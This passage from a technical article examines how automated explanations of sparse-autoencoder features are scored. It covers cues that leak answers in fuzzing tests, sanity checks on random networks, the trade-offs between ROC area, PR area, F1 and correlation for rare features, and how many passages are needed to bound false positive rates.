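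However, the rule requires *n*, which the software calculates from the activations and doesn't give to the judge. Chen therefore tried a rule that compares the number of marks in each passage across a run and returns "yes" for any passage with fewer than the maximum. Another rule uses one passage at a time and returns "yes" if its marks form one unbroken stretch.

| Test set | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Model judges' balanced accuracy |
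|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 500 features | Count rule, given *n* | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 features | Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 features | Single stretch of marks | 0.924 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features | Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features | Single stretch of marks | 0.913 | 0.844 |
| Gemma, 12 features | Count rule, given *n* | 0.981 | 0.794 |
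| Gemma, 12 features | Fewer marks than the run's largest count | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Gemma, 12 features | Single stretch of marks | 0.730 | 0.794 |

Chen devised the two rules that don't need *n* after seeing the first results, so those results could overstate how well the rules work. The 500 new features are a fair test because Chen fixed both rules before scoring those features. For Gemma, the rule based on the largest count is ahead by 0.043 in the table, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.134 to 0.171. The weaker result is therefore well supported for one SAE on GPT-2 small but unresolved elsewhere.

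The stored runs include the judges' answers but not the marks, which Chen had to reconstruct. Rerunning the scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs reproduced each run's passage order. This is good evidence that the reconstruction used the right random numbers and the right *n*, although the exact software version Neuronpedia ran is unknown.

The size of the leak depends on how different the marks are in the two kinds of passage. Let $P_+(k)$ be the share of active passages with $k$ marks and $P_-(k)$ the share of silent ones. The best possible rule based on the number of marks has

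$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert P_+(k) - P_-(k)\rvert\right).$$

If every silent passage has four marks, while 50% of active passages have one, 44% have two and 6% have four, the sum is 0.50 + 0.44 + 0.94 = 1.88 and the best rule scores 0.97. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is zero and no such rule can score above 0.5.

The position cue is just as useful. On the GPT-2 runs, a rule scored 0.979 by answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. Part of that score came from the restarted random number generator. If the software had chosen new positions for each silent passage, the rule would have scored 0.880.

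The same cue affects simulation. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. When only middle tokens are ever active, the rule's correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the middle and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. Take 25 passages of 17 tokens, 20 of them with the same activation in the middle and five silent. Then $\pi$ is 1/17, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks vary in height and nearby tokens are often active too.

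To test the order cue, Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the others. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the explanations but not the order. Chen's rule does well, despite making the same prediction for every token in a passage, because a correlation over all tokens is higher when the predictions match which passages are more active overall. Predicting each passage's true average activation for all of its tokens would score 0.288.

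Of the other two tools, SAEBench has most peaks in the middle of the passage in its detection test, but the test marks no tokens, so a rule has no marks to use. Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, which removes the position cue from simulation. But when it builds a fuzzing test with 32-token passages, it always marks the 25th token of a silent passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only whether this token is marked scores 0.978.

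### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes that a score is evidence about an explanation only if it passes two tests. First, a judge given the real explanation must score higher than the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items. Second, the judge must not beat that rule when given a shuffled explanation, which is one written for a different feature.

Shuffling the explanations is a useful control because it changes nothing else in the test, so a judge that relied on marks or positions would do about as well with the wrong explanation as with the right one. Chen used this control on Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev's average correlation was 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

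Jev was clearly using the explanations, but its score of 0.197 fails Chen's first test because it is below the order rule's 0.227. The test seems too strict here, because no judge saw the order of the passages. The drop from 0.197 to 0.017 is evidence that the explanations contain real information about the neurons. The comparison with the order rule supports the narrower point that 0.197 can't be taken as a measure of how well Jev predicts individual words.

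To separate these abilities, a researcher can split the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-u)} + r_b\sqrt{vu}.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the averages. $v$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $u$ is the same share for the predictions. Jev outscored GPT-4 by 0.037 on these neurons, but only 0.010 of that came from the first term. Most of its advantage came from telling active passages from inactive ones. An explanation deserves credit for correctly naming the subject of the active passages, but it may still be wrong about which words activate the neuron.

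### Removing the cues

The formula for the best marks rule suggests fixing fuzzing by giving silent passages the same pattern of marks as active ones. Chen did this by copying the marks from an active passage onto each silent passage of the same length. On the 500 GPT-2 features, the scores fell to chance, from 0.969 to 0.499 for the count rule and from 0.979 to 0.494 for the middle-token rule.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text for 49 features. Five passages per feature contained a peak at a random position, and up to five more were random text. The middle-token rule's average correlation was now 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it did better with the real explanation for 46 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. So a judge can predict activations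 from an explanation even when it can't use the peak's position as a cue.

These new passages still mix active and random text, so a prediction based only on each passage's true average activation would score 0.166. Jev beat this score for 34 of 49 features, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Splitting Jev's correlation of 0.331 is more informative here, and shows that 0.285 of it comes from differences between words in the same passage.

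Newly cut passages also need the special marker that normally opens a text. When Chen recalculated activations on the stored passages, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it. Joining several centred passages into a longer one does not solve the centring problem, because each peak is still in the middle of its piece. A rule given the boundaries of the pieces scored 0.496 on such passages, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

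### Whether the cues changed any results

A cue in the test items matters less if the judges don't use it. Chen compared active passages from the same run with and without a mark on the middle token. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted passages without the middle mark 24 percentage points less often. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points and could have been chance. Passages with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge, so Gemini's result isn't conclusive. Neither model was less likely to accept active passages that had *n* marks, so the 0.838 did not come from counting marks.

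Removing the mark cues also left Llama's balanced accuracy on the GPT-2 features almost unchanged (−0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003). Balanced accuracy rose by 0.028 for a second judge, Gemma 3 27B, but a quarter of Gemma's responses were in a format the software couldn't read.

Chen then rescored a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the SAE with 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and the one with 16,000 had 0.73. With Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap between the two SAEs by 0.004, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015, so the marks had little effect on Llama's comparison. Llama scored the larger SAE slightly lower both before and after the change, and neither gap was clearly different from zero, so the result doesn't confirm the published ranking.

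The position cue was not shown to change rankings either. Across 49 features, the ranking by Jev's scores on the stored passages had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking by its scores on the new passages, and 0.51 with the ranking from the middle-token rule. This did not count as harm under a criterion Chen had set in advance. When Chen added a position cue to half of a set of features, the same criterion detected no harm in 200 attempts. But the added cue had hardly changed the ranking, so it remains unknown whether the test can detect a real reordering.

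Centring also didn't explain why Jev's average was higher on the stored passages (0.478) than on the new ones (0.331). In a separate experiment, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. Chen's results therefore make it hard to interpret a score such as 0.838 on its own, but they don't show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

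### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Another kind of control keeps the test the same and changes the network. People readily find patterns in what activates a meaningless unit. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest along 25 of the model's own coordinates and along 33 random directions. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the coordinates and 82% of the sets for the random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

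Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
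- a similar model that kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers every time a token appeared

Llama 3.1 70B explained and judged 100 features from each SAE. The researchers scored how well Llama ranked correctly marked passages above incorrectly marked ones, with 0.5 as chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models.

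The control is also relevant to Chen's findings. If cues in the marks had been enough for Llama to tell the passages apart, the control should have scored well too, because it went through the same software.

A random network can have features with accurate explanations because it still processes the same input in the same way. The word "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers scramble that list identically each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "papers". One feature of an untrained model in the study fired on this word. The label "the word 'papers'" would describe that feature correctly, with few false positives or misses, and would deserve a high score. In the control, "papers" enters as a different list of numbers each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern from which to learn such a feature.

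The same reasoning applies to combinations of concepts. If a model's input $x$ is a mixture $Dz$ of a few active concepts $z$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, a mixture of the same concepts in new directions. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in small simulations that random networks preserve this structure and may even strengthen it, but they did not determine which effect explains their results.

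So the score was not wrong about these features. It measures whether a label predicts activity, and a label can do this even if the network has learned nothing. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, asks which of the structures they find come from the input, the model's processing or the researchers' own minds, and an explanation score can't distinguish between these sources.

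Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $i$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. They calculated it from each feature's strongest examples. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the randomised ones it stayed low. The trained models also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control had high entropy and poor explanations.

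Replies to the first version of the paper focused on single-token features. In the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that these features are the easiest to explain and would account for the similar scores. The commenter also noted that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a random one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse. This is largely compatible with the paper, which says that SAEs may well capture more from trained models and that average explanation scores don't show it.

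### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the features' directions. They fixed the decoder at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

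For each SAE, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged the explanations on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 random passages where it was silent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). The soft-frozen SAE also scored close to the ordinary one, 0.73 against 0.72, when the researchers used features to change specific facts in the model's answers.

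This is weaker evidence about explanations than it appears, because an explanation score depends on when a feature fires. The encoder determines that, and the soft-frozen version had a fully trained encoder. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, which made the features' activity random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the test did detect the difference.

The soft-frozen directions were also not entirely random. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with an unrelated, learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of closely matching a given concept, but it can still partly match one.

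Ordinary SAEs also did better in the researchers' own significance tests. They beat the versions with random parts in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 on identifying concepts from a single feature and 20 of 30 on changing facts. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They rightly recommend that a new type of SAE should clearly outperform versions with random parts before anyone treats its scores as evidence that it has found real features.

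Other tests separate trained networks from random ones more sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for trained versions of three models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained versions. An unsupervised search of the untrained models found only one feature, which fired on unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed".

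*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds to Heap and colleagues by testing how features affect a model's answers. It compares each labeled group of features with a random group of the same size, drawn from the same layers. If changing the labeled group affects the answer more than changing the random group does, the difference can't be due to the number of features or their layers.

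The most relevant check for the lying feature is whether it depends on a few words. A random network could easily have a feature that fires on "lied" or "liar", and the label "someone in the passage is lying" might score well on it. A researcher can test for this with passages where someone lies but none of these words appear.

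## Choosing a summary number: ROC curves, precision and their rivals

After removing the giveaway cues, the researcher still has to turn the judge's answers into a score. So far the judge has mostly answered yes or no, but it can also rate how well each passage fits the explanation. Paulo and colleagues point out that the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers can show how certain it is. They also tried two ratings that need no answer from a judge. One is the similarity between the embeddings of the explanation and the passage. The other, called surprisal, is how much the explanation raises the probability that a language model assigns to the passage.

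### From ratings to a ROC curve

Suppose a judge rates how well six passages fit an explanation, from 0 to 10. The three active passages get 9, 7 and 4, and the three silent ones get 6, 2 and 1. If a rating of 7 or more counts as a fit, sensitivity is two in three and there are no false positives. Lowering the cutoff to 4 raises sensitivity to 100%, but one of the three silent passages becomes a false positive.

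A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every cutoff. The vertical axis is sensitivity and the horizontal axis is the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cutoff is so high that nothing fits, and ends at the top right, where it is so low that everything fits.

The area under the curve, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses as its score, is the chance that a random active passage gets a higher rating than a random silent one. With $n_+$ active passages rated $s_i$ and $n_-$ silent passages rated $s_j$, it is

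$$\text{ROC area} = \frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right).$$

The six passages make nine pairs of one active and one inactive passage. The active passage has the higher rating in eight of them, so the area is 0.89. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5. The area is also the average sensitivity over all false positive rates, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* points out. If the judge says only yes or no, the curve has a single corner and the area under it equals balanced accuracy.

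The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on prevalence, because sensitivity is computed only from the active passages and the false positive rate only from the silent ones. If every silent passage appeared a thousand times, the number of pairs and the number of correctly ordered pairs would both be multiplied by a thousand, so the area would stay the same.

The best argument for using ROC area to compare features is that it doesn't depend on how often each feature is active. Suppose two labels each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. If one feature is active on 1% of passages and the other on 0.001%, the first label has a precision of 94% and the second 1.6%. A ranking by precision would mostly put common features first. ROC area would treat the two labels as equally good, and the researcher could test each on active and silent passages in any convenient ratio. The choice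 of silent passages still matters, since including near misses lowers the area.

### The lying label at a second cutoff

Suppose the researcher made the error table for the lying label by counting ratings of 8 or more as a fit. If the researcher lowers the cutoff to 5, evasions and half-truths also count as fits. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 99%. In a million passages, the label then covers 950 of the 1,000 active ones, but also 9,990 silent ones.

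| Summary | Cutoff of 8 | Cutoff of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99.95% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Precision | 61.5% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Balanced accuracy improves while the label becomes nearly useless for predicting when the feature will fire. In the letters of the error table, balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+c}+\frac{d}{b+d}\right).$$

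Balanced accuracy measures how often the judge would be right if half of all passages were active. The 9,490 extra false positives hardly affect it because it divides them by 999,000 silent passages.

F1 is $2a/(2a+b+c)$. It measures how well the passages that fit the label match the passages that activate the feature. It leaves out the huge number of passages that do neither and counts false positives at full weight.

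Correlation measures how closely the predictions follow the activity. With yes-or-no values, it is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Unlike F1, correlation also works with graded values, so it can give credit for predicting how strongly a feature fires.

The usual ways of picking a cutoff from a ROC curve favour 5 here, although it is the worse cutoff. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, describes choosing the point nearest the top left corner, where sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. The cutoff of 5 is only 0.05 from that corner, while the cutoff of 8 is 0.20 away. The tutorial also gives a rough guide that rates any area under the curve above 0.9 as excellent. The lying label's area is 0.97 when straight lines join its two points to the ends of the curve.

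### Where the area comes from

About 99% of that area lies to the right of the second cutoff, at false positive rates above 1%. Precision there cannot exceed 9.1%, even with perfect sensitivity. Nobody who needed to predict this feature's activity would use such a cutoff, yet these cutoffs almost entirely determine the score. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports the same complaint from medicine. It also reports the objection that patients don't come to a doctor in pairs, one sick and one well, so it is unclear what the chance of ranking a pair correctly means for treating them.

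One remedy is to measure only the useful part of the curve. The partial area up to a false positive rate of $f$, divided by $f$, is the average sensitivity in that range:

$$\frac{1}{f}\int_0^f \text{sensitivity}(u)\,du.$$

A range can also start from a minimum sensitivity. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study that compared a computer program with radiologists at finding cancer in mammograms. The researchers considered only sensitivities of at least 90%, because they thought missing a cancer was worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In that range the program was significantly better (p = 0.03), but the areas under the full curves did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

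The partial area has the drawback of depending on the range of false positive rates chosen. For the lying label, the average sensitivity is 0.85 for rates up to 1%, but 0.60 for rates up to 0.1%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* also warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve replaces the false positive rate with precision. At each cutoff $k$, from strictest to most lenient, the researcher calculates precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ (another name for sensitivity). The area under the curve, also called average precision, is

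$$\text{PR area} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})P_k .$$

Average precision measures how precise the label is, on average, as the cutoff drops to take in more of the active passages. A judge that guesses at random scores about the same as the prevalence, the share of passages that are active.

For the lying label's two cutoffs, the PR area is 0.51. It would rise to 0.97 if the researcher tested the label on equal numbers of active and random silent passages. The ROC area would be 0.97 in both cases. A published PR area is therefore hard to interpret without the share of test passages that were active. However, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, warns that ROC area can hide poor precision when positive cases are rare.

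Many researchers conclude that PR area is simply better for rare conditions. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that it is wrong as a general rule. Let $t$ be the rating of a randomly chosen active passage, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of silent passages with a higher rating, $F(t)$ the share of all passages with a higher rating, and $p$ the prevalence. Then

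$$\text{ROC area} = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

PR area differs from ROC area mainly in dividing by $F(t)$, which gives more weight to errors among the highest-rated passages. At the lying label's strict cutoff, 0.13% of passages fit the label, so PR area multiplies the false positive rate by about 770. At the lenient cutoff, 1.1% fit and the multiplier is about 91. ROC area weights all errors equally, so swapping two neighbouring passages that are in the wrong order raises it by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking.

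This emphasis on the top of the ranking can harm groups in which the condition is rare. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ratings most improved the overall score. Choosing by PR area mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment it made the ratings for the 1% group worse. Choosing by ROC area helped both. The evidence from four real datasets was mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and clearer where they differed more. Similarly, if a feature fires mostly on English text, a researcher who selects its label by PR area may choose one that works well in English but poorly in Serbian.

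### Adding and removing labels at random

The lying label is a single invented example. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues systematically tested whether 18 scoring methods detect explanations that are too broad or too narrow. They started with neurons whose correct concept was known and a record of which inputs contain that concept, then introduced errors into the record in two ways.

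The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by removing the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001.

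They ran the tests in eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2. The GPT-2 neurons were in the final layer, where each one predicts a particular next token, so the text itself showed the right answer. For neurons in the middle of an image model, the "correct" concept was whichever available label best overlapped with the neuron's strongest activations. The researchers also simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present. To pass, a method had to detect the damage more than 90% of the time in both tests, averaged over the real neurons and again over the simulated ones. These are the results for real neurons:

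| Scoring method | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Failed |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Failed |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Failed |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Failed |
| ROC area | 95.0% | 59.2% | Failed |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Failed |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Failed |
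| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Failed |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passed |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passed |
| PR area | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passed |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passed |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passed |

Intersection over union, $a/(a+b+c)$, always ranks explanations in the same order as F1, so there is no reason to report both. Balanced accuracy and ROC area also failed when the researchers treated the feature as the detector, but they missed narrow explanations instead of broad ones. PR area with the feature as detector and a score based on mutual information both gave unclear results.

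Some results differ from the averages. In the missing-labels test, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons in the final layer of a model trained to recognise places. The formula guarantees a fall on average, so many of the falls in that layer were probably too small for the test to count.

### Why the failing scores fail

Recall is $a/(a+c)$, which doesn't count false positives. Extra labels can only add to $a$, so recall can't fall. Precision is $a/(a+b)$. Removing labels at random shrinks $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion on average, which leaves the ratio unchanged. But precision fell for 45.7% of neurons because the random removal sometimes took a slightly larger share of the true positives than of the false positives.

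The other failures occur because the neurons rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and its explanation is perfect. Doubling the number of inputs that fit the explanation creates as many false positives as there are active inputs. Specificity then falls by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, balanced accuracy by half that, and accuracy by $\gamma$. All three drops approach zero as the neuron gets rarer, but F1 falls from 1 to 2/3 however rare it is. The table shows how far the scores of ideal neurons fell in the extra-labels test.

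| Scoring method | Active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| PR area | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | Under 0.0001 |

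If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, a label that covers twice as many passages as it should can have a balanced accuracy of 0.9995 and a precision of 50%. Real neurons followed the same pattern. Balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for every neuron in a set of bird photographs where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, but for fewer than 10% of neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

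Mean activation difference, which is a neuron's average activation on fitting inputs minus its average on non-fitting ones, has the reverse problem. Removing half of the labels at random barely changes the score, because the average for fitting inputs stays about the same and the few active inputs that move to the much larger non-fitting group have little effect on its average. Rank correlation fails both tests because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, and their order dominates the result.

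Correlation passes on all inputs but fails on a top-and-random sample (here, 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones), because the random inputs rarely include any of the extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why OpenAI's high-scoring explanations did so poorly in the later audit of 300 neurons. The same reasoning applies to F1 and PR area, so switching to a method that passed won't help researchers who test on strong activations and random text unless they also reweight the results to match the mix of inputs in ordinary text.

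These tests need not contradict McDermott and colleagues, who see no general advantage for PR area when positives are rare. ROC area does fall very slightly when a perfect explanation becomes too broad, so with a complete and error-free record it would still rank the perfect explanation first. With a few hundred passages and an imperfect judge, however, chance would usually hide a difference of 0.0005. This practical failure matters for SAE features because they are so rare.

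Random changes are a crude model of a bad explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories, replacing a concept with the next broader one in a dictionary of word relations. The methods that had passed the earlier test also passed this one. Balanced accuracy still failed, though it detected 65% of these broader concepts, compared with none of the random ones.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. In a second experiment, the researchers used each method to score every neuron-concept pair in ten settings, then measured how well it ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking would score 1. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, PR area at 0.84, F1 at 0.81, ROC area at 0.77, recall at 0.67 and top-and-random correlation at 0.66. Most of these neurons were in final layers, and the researchers caution that neurons in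 earlier layers may differ.

Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither test detects. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, cosine similarity's score in this experiment fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05. The other methods' scores stayed the same. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the average first.

### Why early scores favoured recall

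Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the bias towards broad explanations a year earlier. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they wrote that the 2023 simulation score depended disproportionately on recall. In their example, an explanation covering every "stop" scored well for a "don't stop" feature like the one described earlier. They expected the problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific.

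"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" calls precision "extremely expensive" to measure, because GPT-4 would have to simulate the feature on a great deal of text. The paper instead uses Neuron to Graph, a method that needs much less computation and writes explanations as patterns of tokens. It takes a passage that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at half strength or more. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to see which ones matter, and turns the rest into wildcards. A program can check the resulting pattern against any amount of text without a judge. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The method can express only very simple patterns, so the second feature may still be meaningful despite its low scores.

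Since then, yes-or-no scoring has made it much cheaper to test ordinary English explanations on passages where the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B. Detection cost $588 and fuzzing $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 for the form that doesn't need the judge's internal probabilities. Comparing embeddings cost about $50 but was among the least reliable methods. Its rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations was 0.32, against 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing.

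Human checks have become cheaper too. In their crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their sampling and rating methods cut the cost of comparing image-model explanations from $108,000 to $720.

A few passages generated from an explanation can be enough to expose very low precision. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, while texts about the programming language Dart, which the paper's own explanation included, activated it strongly. Like other tests on generated text, this one can't show how often a label will be wrong in ordinary text. That still requires a very precise measurement of specificity.

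### Matching the number to the use

McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC area for comparing methods when nobody yet knows how people will use them, because it doesn't favour any particular cutoff. It therefore suits a comparison of two explainer models on the same features and passages. But ROC area barely changes when a rare feature gets a broad label, so the researcher should also report F1 or PR area, weighted to match ordinary text.

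They recommend PR area when false positives are expensive, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising molecules. Similarly, someone who searches a library of features for "deception" and plans to study the first few results needs those results to be right, but is unaffected by errors near the bottom of the ranking.

An auditor who uses the lying feature as an alarm has a fixed detector, so a pair of error rates is more useful than the area under a curve. The explanation's precision is the share of lies that the alarm catches, and its sensitivity is the share of alarms that are real. F1 combines the two. Balanced accuracy leaves out precision and averages sensitivity with specificity, which is close to 100% for almost any label of a rare feature.

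The best cutoff for deciding what fits a label also depends on the text. In ordinary text, F1 for the lying label is 0.70 at the strict cutoff and 0.16 at the lenient one. If the feature were active on 5% of passages and the error rates stayed the same, precision at the lenient cutoff would be 83% and the two F1 scores would be almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.89. Readers can redo this calculation for their own text if a researcher publishes sensitivity, specificity and the cutoff used, but not from the area under the ROC curve alone.

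## How many passages and how many repeats

The error rates for the lying label came from a million passages. Real tests use far fewer, often at most 50, and a sample that small gives little information about a rare error.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a label wrongly fits a share $f$ of silent passages. In a random sample of $n$ silent passages, the chance of finding no false positives is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% limit on $f$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

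$$f_{\text{max}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 50 passages, the limit is 5.8%. The table shows the limit for other sample sizes, and the precision the lying label would have at each limit if sensitivity is 80% and the feature is active on one passage in 1,000.

| Silent passages tested, with no false positives | Upper limit on false positive rate | Lowest compatible precision |
|---|---|---|
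| 5 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 62% |
| 34,000 | 0.009% | 90% |

Neuronpedia's stored runs for GPT-2 small have five passages where the feature doesn't activate, and SAEBench uses ten random passages. Even if a label produces no false positives on 50 non-activating passages, its precision could be anywhere from 1.4% to 100%.

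Even a good label can produce false positives. A label with an actual false positive rate of 0.01% would have a 45% chance of producing at least one in 6,000 passages. With one false positive, the researcher would need about 9,500 passages in total to show that the rate is below 0.05%, and with two, about 12,600.

The Wald interval, the most familiar confidence interval, doesn't show this uncertainty. It is $\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/n}$, where $\hat q$ is the measured rate, so its width is zero when the researcher finds no errors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAE features change when the SAE is retrained, gives both Wald and Wilson intervals for how often certain words appear in explanations. It notes that Wilson intervals are usually better calibrated near 0 and 1. For no errors in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. This upper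 limit is higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

### Strata and shared documents

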